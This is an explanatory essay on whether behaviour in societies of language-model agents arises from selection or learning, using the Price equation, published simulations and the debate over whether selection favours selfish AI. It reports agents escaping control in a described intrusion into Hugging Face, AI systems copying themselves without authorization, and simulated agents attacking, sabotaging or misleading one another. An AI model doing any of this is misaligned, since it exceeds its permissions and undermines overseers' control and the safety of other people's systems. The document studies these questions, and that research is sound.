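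To see which process mattered, Gupta and colleagues switched them off separately in runs of up to 50 rounds:

| What the villagers could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from others' results nor vote | 16.2 |
| Learn from others' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a policy only | 27.1 |

The paper tests the first two figures against the overall average of 21.0 but not against each other, so the small difference between them may be chance. Voting made a larger difference. Villagers may have selected good policies, or any common policy might have helped by coordinating them. Showing everyone a randomly chosen proposal would separate the two explanations.

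Selection needs variety, and among the simple programs, villages that mixed altruistic and selfish members did best when fish were plentiful. Mixed villages of language models had no consistent advantage, which Gupta and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of explicit copying. Their explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of villager also differ in how they make every other decision.

### Learning and evolution in separate networks

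The language models discussed so far all had frozen weights. If training also updates an agent's weights, the agent can both learn and inherit through them, which makes learning and inheritance harder to tell apart. Wang, Hughes and colleagues worked on this problem at DeepMind in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), using small neural networks, years before societies of language-model agents appeared.

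The agents collect apples in two simple video games. Five agents play at a time, drawn from a population of 50. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so fast picking destroys the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water source, which earns them nothing.

Each agent has two networks. A policy network chooses its actions, and reinforcement learning keeps adjusting this network's weights. A much smaller reward network looks at how many apples everyone has been getting and adds an internal reward or penalty:

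total reward = reward from the game + internal reward

The reward network's weights change only when the program copies a successful network and mutates the copy, never through reinforcement learning. Learning therefore changes how an agent pursues its rewards, while what it finds rewarding changes only through evolution.

Wang and colleagues took further steps to separate the processes. They let agents play for 4 million steps before evolution began, so the program could judge each network on enough games. In one version, they put the reward networks in a separate population, and all five players in a game used the same reward network with different policies. The program scored the reward network by the group's total and each policy by its own player's result. They also ran a comparison without reward networks, in which the group's total return fell to about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

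Agents with their own reward networks and random partners did no better than this in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues say these networks tended to evolve selfishly. Shared networks, scored by the group's total, did well in both games. The learning algorithm was the same, so the improvement came from how the program shared and scored the reward networks.

The separation is incomplete, however. When the program replaced a weak policy network with a copy of a better one, the copy included everything the better one had learned. Wang and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after Lamarck, who believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. A policy could therefore improve through its own learning or by inheriting another's. The comparison runs used the same copying, so they show what the reward networks added but not what learning would have achieved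 alone. Testing that would require each new agent to start with an untrained policy.

### Naming what spread

A claim that something evolved should name the thing that was copied. In these experiments it was rarely the agent:

| Experiment | What spread |
|---|---|
| 512 users | A choice of model and attitude |
| Donor game | Advice, in rewritten form |
| Lake with simple programs | Strategies, as lists of numbers |
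| Lake with language models | The winning community policy |
| Apple games | Reward networks and trained policies |

"The agents evolved" is accurate when the program copies whole agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with the code of its coding agents. If a copy carries over only a prompt or a memory file, then only the prompt or the memory file evolved. Anyone with the log can check a claim such as "the rule 'take 8' spread from five agents to nine" by counting the copies. If there are no copies to count, the log supports only the claim that the agents' behaviour changed.

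## Measuring how much of a change is selection

In many agent societies, the program copies and removes agents while they are learning. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the resulting change in average behaviour into two parts, one of which measures selection.

### The equation and its symbols

To use the equation, choose two moments in a run and one behaviour to measure. For the fishing agents, the behaviour can be an agent's take, meaning here the fraction of the fish within its reach that it catches in a round. The equation is:

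Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is an agent's take at the first moment, z̄ is the average take of all the agents present then, and Δz̄ is the change in the average by the second moment.
- w is the number of agents at the second moment that come from this agent. If the agent is still there, it counts as one, and so does each of its copies. An agent that dropped out without leaving copies has a w of 0. The average of w is w̄.
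- Δz is the average take of those later agents minus the original agent's take.
- E means the average over all agents present at the first moment.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if agents with a high take tend to have a high w.

The part with the covariance is the selection term, and the other part is the transmission term. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from definitions alone. In this notation, the derivation has four steps:

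1. Each original agent accounts for w later agents, whose average take is z + Δz. The later average is therefore E(w(z + Δz))/w̄.
2. Multiplied out, this is E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.
3. Subtracting the original average z̄ gives (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.
4. The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z.

The equation is therefore true of any complete log, whatever caused the change.

### Four histories of ten agents

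Suppose ten agents have an average take of 0.3. Four things might happen next.

**A. Everyone learns.** All ten agents start by taking 0.3 and learn to take 0.5. Every agent has a w of 1, so the covariance between w and the take is 0. Each agent's Δz is 0.2, so the transmission term is also 0.2.

**B. The program copies high takers.** Five agents take 0.1, and five take 0.5. The low takers leave no descendants, while each high taker stays and gets one exact copy. The average of w × z is (5 × 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.5, w̄ is 1, and the average of z is 0.3, so the selection term is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Copies behave like their parents, so the transmission term is 0.

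**C. Low takers drop out.** The agents start as in B, but nobody replaces the five that leave. Now w̄ is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1. Dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of 0.2 again.

**D. Newcomers start at the default.** This is like B, except that a newcomer inherits only its parent's strength score and gets the standard prompt. The model takes 0.3 with that prompt. Each high taker accounts for one agent at 0.5 and one at 0.3, so its Δz is −0.1.

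| History | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Everyone learns | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B. The program copies high takers | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C. Low takers drop out | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D. Newcomers start at the default | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The average would show the same rise from 0.3 to 0.5 whether the cause was learning, copying or attrition. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) demonstrates the problem over a longer period, using 1,000 simulated singers who each learned from five members of the previous generation. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked teachers at random but forgot details, which simplified the songs. In a third, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed this advantage. The average song became simpler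 in much the same way over 20 generations in all three versions, even though selection favoured complex songs in the third.

### A selection term without heredity

The selection term is 0.2 in B, C and D, but newcomers inherit their parents' take only in B. This is possible because Price separated selection from reproduction and heredity, and thought it could apply to collections of inanimate objects, as *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) explains. A positive selection term therefore shows only that agents with a higher take were better represented later.

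An agent's w is the sum of two counts, whether it stayed (0 or 1) and how many copies it left, so the covariance also splits into a part from attrition and a part from copying. Attrition and copying each account for half of the selection term in B, while attrition accounts for all of it in C.

Heredity must be tested separately, by checking whether newcomers with different parents behave differently. Even B doesn't provide this evidence, because all its parents take 0.5. If the model's default were also 0.5, newcomers that inherited nothing would produce the same log.

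Without heredity, selection can continue indefinitely without changing the average. After the first replacement in D, five agents take 0.5 and five take 0.3. Each time the program then removes the lower takers and copies the higher ones, the selection term is 0.1, the transmission term is −0.1, and the average stays at 0.4.

Luck can also produce a selection term. If five of the ten agents in C had dropped out at random, the term would still have been 0.12 or more about one time in ten. Gardner solves this by replacing each agent's actual w with its expected value over everything that could have happened. In a simulation, researchers can estimate this value by rerunning the same starting agents many times and averaging each agent's w.

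### What the transmission term combines

*The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) describes the transmission term as containing every evolutionary force other than selection. In an agent society, these include in-context adaptation, memory accumulation, weight updates and mutation bias (the tendency of copying to alter a trait in one direction). The term sums these effects, so opposite effects can cancel.

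Suppose the five surviving agents in D also learn to take 0.7, while the newcomers still start at 0.3. The new average is 0.5, the selection term is 0.2, and the transmission term is 0. These figures are the same as in B, where nobody learned and every copy was perfect.

Calculating the term separately for continuing agents and newcomers solves this. In this example, continuing agents make up half of the later population and have raised their take by 0.2, which contributes 0.1. Newcomers make up the other half and take 0.2 less than their parents, which contributes −0.1. A newcomer's first-round take should also be kept separate from its later takes, or anything it learns after arriving will look like a copying error.

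There is more than one way to divide a change between the two terms. The standard transmission term gives more weight to agents with a higher w. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses an alternative, favoured by the philosopher Samir Okasha, that uses the plain average of Δz and moves all effects of w into the other term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z + Δz)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Suppose the low takers in B had raised their take from 0.1 to 0.3 just before they dropped out. In the standard version, the selection term is still 0.2 and the transmission term is 0, because those agents contributed nothing to the later population. In the alternative, each term is 0.1. Both versions are valid, but a study that reports "the share due to selection" has to state which one it used.

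A study that measures selection also has to state what it counted. When four of the ten agents in the earlier example switched from the rule "take 3" to "take 8", the average catch rose by 2. If we count agents, every w is 1, so the selection term is 0 and the transmission term is 2. If we count copies of the rules, the selection term is 2 and the transmission term is 0. Gardner calls whatever is counted the unit of selection.

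### The records a study needs

*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* lists what the calculation requires: an earlier population, a later one, the trait value of every member of both, and a link from each descendant to its ancestor. For an agent society, this means keeping three logs:

1. **Identity.** Give each agent a permanent label, and record when it joined and left. Reusing the label of a dead agent for its replacement would make turnover look like learning.
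2. **Parentage.** For each newcomer, record which agent it came from and what the program copied.
3. **Behaviour.** Record what each agent did in each round.

If no agents join, as in A and C, the parentage log is empty and the other two logs are enough. If agents do join, a study without a parentage log can still show who stayed and how they changed, but it can't show how much of the newcomers' behaviour is due to selection and how much to transmission.

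Some newcomers have several parents. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, each of the six newcomers reads advice from all six survivors. One can credit each survivor with a sixth of each newcomer, which gives survivors a w of 2 and eliminated agents a w of 0. The selection term is then the survivors' average giving minus the average giving of all twelve agents.

This kind of division fails when individuals influence each other. Nettle's example is two people who keep revising a theory in response to each other's comments, so that neither is the ancestor of the other. The same is true of agents that negotiate a norm over many rounds. It is safer to treat such agents as continuing individuals, each with a w of 1, and to report the change as learning.

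### A simulated society of hunter-gatherers

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society with both inheritance and learning. Eight agents running on GPT-5-mini gather plants, hunt, talk, share health points, rob and fight. Each agent's prompt gives it one of four moral types, with two agents per type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who care back, kin-focused agents about their relatives, and selfish agents only about surviving and having many children. The selfish agents' willingness to lie, steal and fight is written into their prompt, so the simulation can test how well each type does but cannot show how agents become selfish.

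An agent's type never changes, and its children inherit that type without mutation. At every step, the agent rewrites a long-term memory that contains the history of its hunts, its judgement of each agent it has dealt with, its plans for its family and any strategies it has learned. The paper does not say whether children inherit this memory.

To apply the Price equation, let z be 1 for a selfish agent and 0 for any other. The average of z is the selfish share of the population, which starts at 0.25. Because types never change, the transmission term is always 0, and the selection term accounts for any change in the share. Here the Price equation reduces to the generation-by-generation form of the replicator equation. Deaths among the founders alone cannot explain the result. The founders start at age 10 and die by 20, so any agent alive at the end, 80 steps later, is at least four generations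 removed from them.

Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which each type still had a living member at the end:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Less communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, selfish agents died out while others survived, and the selection term was −0.25 in each. In the two runs where everyone died, w̄ is 0, so the equation is undefined. Calculating the term for the four runs in which selfish agents survived would require their share of the final population, which these counts do not include.

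With only two founders per type, luck matters a lot. The table records 34 survivals, an average of 8.5 per type, but the selfish type had only 4. If type made no difference, a given type would have 4 or fewer about 3 percent of the time, so this is fair evidence that selfish agents were at a disadvantage. The totals for the other types (12, 10 and 8) are too close to rank them. The setting clearly mattered for kin-focused agents, which survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the runs with scarce resources or less communication.

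These results concern types, but behaviour can change even if the mix of types does not. In the action logs, only selfish agents committed robbery. If their share of the population stayed at a quarter but each learned to rob twice as often, the average rate of robbery would double. All of that change would be in the transmission term, and a count of types would not show it. Zhou and colleagues' software records ancestry and each agent's actions, so they could do this calculation.

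Learning also affected which types survived. When types were hidden, selfish founders joined in with the others and had children. Over time, the others noticed that these families never shared, and stopped hunting with them, and the selfish descendants then starved. The selection term includes the whole decline, although what the neighbours had learned helped to cause it. In one run with visible types, a reciprocal agent proposed killing both selfish founders at the first step, before it had any experience of them. Both were dead by step 15, without children, and the selection term was −0.25, the same as when types were hidden.

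### Explanation or bookkeeping

Biologists and economists disagree about whether the Price equation explains change or only describes it. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team", which is true but uninformative. He replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this information. In his view, the equation gives a general definition of selection, and prediction requires more specific models.

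*The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that this generality makes the terms meaningless unless one assumes something about how fitness depends on the trait. Suppose three agents take 0.1, four take 0.3 and three take 0.5, and only those that take 0.3 survive. The average stays at 0.3, so the selection term is 0, even though survival depended entirely on how much each agent took. If the trait is instead each agent's distance from 0.3, the selection term is −0.12. The equation is correct both times, but only someone who already suspected that taking a moderate amount was best would have chosen the second measure.

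*The Generalized Price Equation* responds with a family of similar equations, one for each statistical model that might have produced the data. Each equation has a meaningful interpretation only if its model is correct. The original Price equation corresponds to the simplest model, in which success changes linearly with the trait. Even with a better model, these equations do not forecast the outcome of selection. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's related work, notes that his method, like the linear one, needs that outcome as an input.

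By 1973, Price was disappointed with his equation. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of a population. The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to w against z. In B, the variance is 0.04 and the slope is 5, which gives 0.2. If the agents had taken 0.2 and 0.4 instead, the variance would have been 0.01, and the same slope would have given 0.05. A society with a larger selection term may therefore just have more varied agents, so comparisons between societies should also report the slope and the variance.

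Frank (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. He treats the split as purely descriptive, but a researcher can add a causal claim about what would have happened if one factor had changed while the others stayed fixed. For the hunter-gatherers with hidden types, one such claim is that selfish families would have lasted longer if their neighbours had kept no memories. A researcher cannot determine whether that is true from even a complete log of an ordinary run.

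## What learning and selection each imply about selfishness

Whether learning makes agents selfish depends on what the program rewards, and whether selection does depends on what the program copies. A public goods game with four players illustrates both.

Each player holds 10 tokens and can put them into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing. A token in the pool therefore returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

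| Givers in the group | Each giver earns | Each withholder earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

Whatever the others do, a player who switches from withholding to giving loses 6 tokens and the other three gain 4 each, so the group total rises by 6. Withholding is therefore selfish in its effect, regardless of the player's motive.

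### The reward and the copying rule

Suppose a player learns by Cross's rule, with small steps and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It learns to take whichever action always earns more reward, which is withholding if the reward is its own payoff and giving if the reward is the group total.

Even a player rewarded only by its own payoff may learn to give if the others react to what it does. Suppose the other three give until someone withholds, and then withhold for good. A player who always withholds earns 22 tokens in the first round and 10 in each later round, while one who always gives earns 16 in every round. Both strategies earn 32 tokens over two rounds, but over three rounds giving earns 48 and withholding earns 42.

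The copying rule matters in the same way under selection. For example, one group might have three givers and one withholder, and another might have one giver and three withholders, so half of the eight players are givers. If the program copies players in proportion to their own payoffs, the givers' share falls from 50 to 38 percent, because they earned only 40 of the 104 tokens. If it copies whole groups in proportion to their totals of 58 and 46 tokens, the givers' share rises to 53 percent.

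Giving can also spread when the program copies individuals, provided that givers mostly play with other givers. If the four givers form one group and the four withholders another, the givers earn 16 tokens each and the withholders 10, and the givers' share rises to 62 percent. Giving costs a player 6 tokens, and each giver among its three partners brings it 4. Givers therefore earn more than withholders only if they average over 1.5 more givers among their partners than withholders do. Random grouping in a large population doesn't produce that difference. A single withholder can also exploit a group of givers. If it replaces one of them, it earns 22 tokens while the remaining givers earn 12 each.

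Learning and selection can favour different behaviour under the same conditions. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and the rule in the other 20 percent. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce.

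An individual succeeds most often by always choosing the task, so a learner rewarded for its own success would tend to do that. But if every copy did so, the line would die out the first time the environment rewarded following the rule. The line grows fastest in the long run when 80 percent of copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule, though an individual using that mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time. Brennan and colleagues point out that the best mixture can change if copies face different conditions or if those making the unrewarded choice still leave some offspring.

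### Five conclusions that may not follow

Suppose four agents running on the same frozen model play the public goods game for 30 rounds and may give any number of tokens. Each gives 8 tokens in round 1 and 1 token in round 30. The program doesn't remove any agents or copy anything, but a report says that the agents "evolved to be selfish". Someone who takes this literally might draw five conclusions.

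If a program copied players by their own payoffs and grouped them at random, withholding would almost certainly take over a large population, as long as some players withheld and copies resembled their parents. Selfishness was not guaranteed in these four agents, which might have kept giving if their prompts had asked them to maximize the group total, or had not shown them the others' falling contributions. But some learners are bound to become selfish, including players who follow Cross's rule with small steps and are rewarded only by their own payoffs in each round.

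Selfishness does not help the agents in this run survive, because no agent can drop out, however few tokens it earns. Withholding even made all four poorer, as each earned 14.8 tokens in round 1 and 10.6 in round 30. A trait that spread by natural selection, by contrast, usually helped its bearers survive or reproduce in the conditions where it spread. If the program shut down low earners, it would be reasonable to conclude that selfishness helps the agents survive. An agent that knew of such a rule might withhold to stay in the run, but that would be planning, which requires no inheritance.

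After a reset, these four agents would return to their starting level of about 8 tokens, like the fishing agents. Withholding would persist if it came instead from updated weights or an inherited prompt.

Without a reset, learned behaviour can be hard to reverse. One learner that Brennan and colleagues study counts how often the environment has rewarded each action. Suppose such an agent starts with a count of 1 each for giving and withholding, and chooses each action in proportion to its count. After 40 rewards for withholding, it withholds 98 percent of the time, and it takes 40 rewards for giving to bring that back to 50 percent. If it remembered only the last ten rewards, five rewards for giving would be enough. A reset would return either agent to 50 percent at once.

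*New agents will share it.* An agent that replaced one of the four in round 31 would probably intend to give about 8 tokens, as they did at first. It might change its mind sooner than they did, perhaps before its first move, if its prompt showed that the others were giving 1 token each. New agents would share the selfishness if they received an older agent's memory or ran on retrained weights. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, copies inherit what an agent has learned.

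Removing the selfish agents can cure selfishness if agents differ from each other and newcomers inherit the differences, as among Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers. But all four agents in the public goods game now withhold, so removal would leave no givers, and replacements would face the same conditions that led the originals to withhold. Even where selfishness is inherited, removing the selfish agents may help only for a while. If mutation produces a new withholder and the program copies high earners, withholding will spread again unless someone changes the copying rule.

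### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

The mistake in these cases is to assume that selection took place. Whether real AI systems undergo selection, and what it would favour, is a separate question. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies and armed forces already subjects AI systems to natural selection, and that this will favour selfish ones.

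Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarize Hendrycks's reasoning. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many of them, they differ in success, and some of their features are kept and copied more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism can evolve where it benefits relatives or where others return the favour, but Hendrycks thinks these exceptions are unlikely to apply to AI systems more capable than people.

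Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but not that it will therefore produce selfishness. Using Godfrey-Smith's framework, they argue that processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian processes, most changes are small, and individuals inherit traits only from their parents. AI developers, by contrast, make large, planned changes, borrow features from rival systems, and can predict, at least roughly, what a change will do.

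*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) argues that the best comparison is with domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but most are friendly because breeders usually kill dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed from them. Fierce competition between companies need not make AI selfish if their customers want safe products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer.

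Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make highly capable AI systems dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. Their emphasis on who controls reproduction fits the results of the public goods game, in which the same payoffs favoured withholding when the program copied individuals and giving when it copied groups.

### The dispute over domestication

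The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In *Evolvable AI*, their 2026 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think that some current techniques, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

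Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes at length their objections to the comparison with domestication. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which do not affect how easily people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them harder to control. Once a system's weights are public, many users and competitors can also copy and modify it, and some will select for harmful traits. Imperfect attempts at control could make matters worse, just as antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria.

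Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved thousands of breeders with different aims. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. He also notes that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while many current agents can run code and use networks. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that the evidence does not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour, so the case shows that capable agents can escape control, but not that selection made them do so.

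Boudry then published a shorter version of his argument in *PNAS*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argued that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives a system power over people. They cited reports of AI systems that copied themselves without authorization, but accepted that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

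Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged animals only by their outward traits for thousands of years. He says that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people, because deceiving them does not affect whether it is copied in the future. In his earlier essay, he said that a Darwinian explanation of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on to their offspring.

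Boudry is right that these requirements are demanding, but his claim about copying is less convincing for a series of models than for one deployed copy. If developers use safety tests to choose which version to build on, and a deceptive version is better at passing them, deception affects which version they copy. He points out that companies retrain models that appear deceptive, but retraining works only against deception they detect.

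Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and disagree mainly about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

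Reproduction outside direct human control might not favour selfishness either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers lines of AI systems that sometimes suffer widespread failures, after which people prefer to restore those that serve human interests. Selection may then favour such systems even if they reproduce more slowly in normal times. This protection lasts only while AI systems need people to restore them. A sufficiently autonomous AI population could keep growing while humanity declined.

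Selfishness may also not be the main concern. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things have a drive to preserve themselves because natural selection eliminated those that failed to survive. He thinks language models lack this drive because they produce outputs for people and take their goals from prompts. For him, the main challenge is making sure they apply the ethical values they have learned from human writing. But his argument is about motives, and a learner with no drive to survive can still withhold every token if its own payoff is its only reward.

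### Runs in which nothing is inherited

None of these arguments about evolution applies to a run in which nothing is inherited. Hendrycks's prediction depends on some systems being copied more than others, and the domestication argument depends on people controlling which systems are copied. The dangers of an ecosystem scenario come from copies that inherit traits and compete. Whether four agents learn to withhold or to give in such a run, the result therefore supports neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich.

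Some theorists would object that natural selection does not need reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines Darwinian evolution as a change in the distribution of variation caused by interactions with the environment that affect fitness. By that definition, attrition might count as evolution, though no agents drop out in the four-agent run. But the predictions about selfish AI would still not apply, because they concern traits that build up over many generations of copying.

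Even if agents inherit nothing during a run, selection can act on models between runs. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each in its own simulated society, and builds the next ten from the version whose agents earned the most tokens for themselves. This selection could favour a tendency to learn to withhold.

Learned behaviour can also be dangerous without any inheritance. Müller and colleagues warn that an AI system could use deception, including deception learned in training, to gain the ability to copy itself. If the copies inherited the behaviour and some left more copies than others, selection could begin to act on the learned behaviour.

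## Finding the source of selfish behaviour in published simulations

If a simulation's program copies nothing, selfish behaviour can come from the model's earlier training, the instructions in the prompt, or experience during the run. Each source needs a different remedy, and blaming evolution leads to the mistaken conclusions described in the previous section. Researchers can often trace the source by checking whether the agents are already selfish in the first round and changing one part of the simulation at a time.

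### A procedure for tracing the source

The first round is the best place to start because the agents have no history yet, so their behaviour comes from the model and its prompt. The ten fishing agents took about 3 units each in round 1 and 8 in round 30. Training and instructions are enough to explain the 3, but the rise depends on something that happened in between. The agents may have learned from experience, or they may have reacted to a shrinking stock without learning anything. To find out, a researcher can show a new agent the stock level of round 30 but no record of earlier rounds. If it takes 8 units straight away, the new conditions are enough to explain the rise.

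The next step is to repeat the simulation with one change at a time:

| What to change | Example | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal | Replace "maximize your own catch" with "maximize the group's catch" | Instructions |
| The framing | Call the situation a game, with the same rules and payoffs | The wording of the instructions |
| The model | Run the same prompts on another company's model | Earlier training |
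| The memory | Leave out the record of earlier rounds | Experience in the run |

Experimenters can easily change two things at once by accident. For instance, when Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused fewer malicious requests, its prompt had gained both stored strategies and an instruction to use them.

Sources can also combine. If an agent attacks others only when it both runs on a particular model and reads a particular sentence, changing either one will stop the attacks. It then makes no sense to ask what percentage of the attacks each one caused.

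### Changing the goal

The Energy Society, published in July 2026, is a good test of the effect of instructions because its two conditions differed mainly in the prompt's goal sentence (the agent's own energy or the group's total). Hansen and colleagues ran five agents for 30 rounds and used the same five random seeds for each setting, so the same questions came up in each.

In the baseline setting, agents donated in none of roughly 550 decisions under the own-energy goal and in about 65 of 560 under the group goal. The goal sentence almost certainly caused this difference. Attrition cannot explain it, because the most frequent donor, an agent running on Gemma4-E4B, made donations in 0 percent of its actions under the own-energy goal and 29 percent under the group goal.

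However, the goal had this effect only when some agents needed help. Nearly all donations went to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. In another setting, all models used the same amount of energy per token, no agent ran out, and nobody donated under either goal. Someone who saw only those runs might conclude that the goal made no difference to how agents treat each other. A first-round check would also reveal little about donations, since no agent needs reviving yet.

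Keeping one's energy was not necessarily selfish, either. A donation moves energy without creating any, and under the group goal the two larger agents used more than twice as much energy as they gained. Reviving them probably lowered the total the donors were trying to maximize.

Sabotage is a more direct sign of selfishness. In one setting, an agent could give up its turn and 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Agents did this four times, and all four cases involved Qwen3-8B under the own-energy goal. This fits the idea that the goal matters, but four cases are too few to establish it. The low number is not strong evidence of goodwill either, since a saboteur gave up the chance to earn energy that round.

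Agents also advised each other before choosing. Under the own-energy goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others while planning to do something else themselves. Agents that succeed at the same job split the reward, so this advice could hurt those who followed it.

Memory made the agents more cautious about hard jobs, but choosing an easier job is not selfish. For donations, memory mattered less than the goal. Without memory, agents still donated in at most 1 percent of their actions under the own-energy goal, while the Gemma agent donated in 16 percent under the group goal. Agents therefore rarely donated in the competitive setting whether or not they had memory.

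In a footnote, Hansen and colleagues write that agents cease to operate when they exhaust their budget, "mirroring selection under resource scarcity", and add that this does not imply that the agents are living organisms. Selection would require copying, whether or not the agents were alive, but no agent leaves descendants and the next run starts with the same five models. "Mirroring attrition" would therefore be more accurate. Selection also cannot explain why the agents try to stay active, because their prompt presents survival as their primary motivation.

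### Changing one sentence of framing

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) reports what agents do when nobody tells them to survive. It adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The language-model agents in this version lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Each agent writes a note at every step and can read its last three notes.

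To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Reproduction takes 150 units, so neither agent could have offspring. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
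|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not state the number of trials, but its percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. This was also the largest gap among eight models, so the comparison needs repeating with more trials.

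If the effect is real, it comes from the wording, because the sentence changes no rule or payoff. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, which disappeared when the situation was presented as a game. But a model might do the same if it were continuing the kind of scene its prompt describes, writing a desperate struggle in one case and a harmless game in the other. The attack rates are consistent with both explanations.

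Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human writing. People often write about staying alive and competing for resources, so a model could pick up these patterns without anyone intending it. The experiment partly supports this claim. With the same prompt, attack rates ranged from 0 to 83.3 percent depending on the model, so something about how the models were made must matter.

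Pre-training was not necessarily responsible for the attacks. Developers usually train models further afterwards, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, and this later training could have produced the attacks in some models or suppressed them in others. All eight models learned from human writing, yet five never attacked. Testing the same model before and after its later training would help separate the effects of the two stages.

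The prompt may also have contributed. It sets no survival goal, but agents read in it that they die without energy and can "attack and kill other agents" to get more. Early tests with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" gave similar results, so the behaviour probably did not depend on the word "kill". A useful further test would use a prompt that describes running out of energy without mentioning death.

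Even experience is hard to rule out in such a short test. One attacker cited an unanswered message in its reasoning, and another cited an earlier attack by the other agent. Masumori and Ikegami report how many trials included an attack but not the step at which it happened. Attacks on the first step would be much stronger evidence that the behaviour came from training and instructions.

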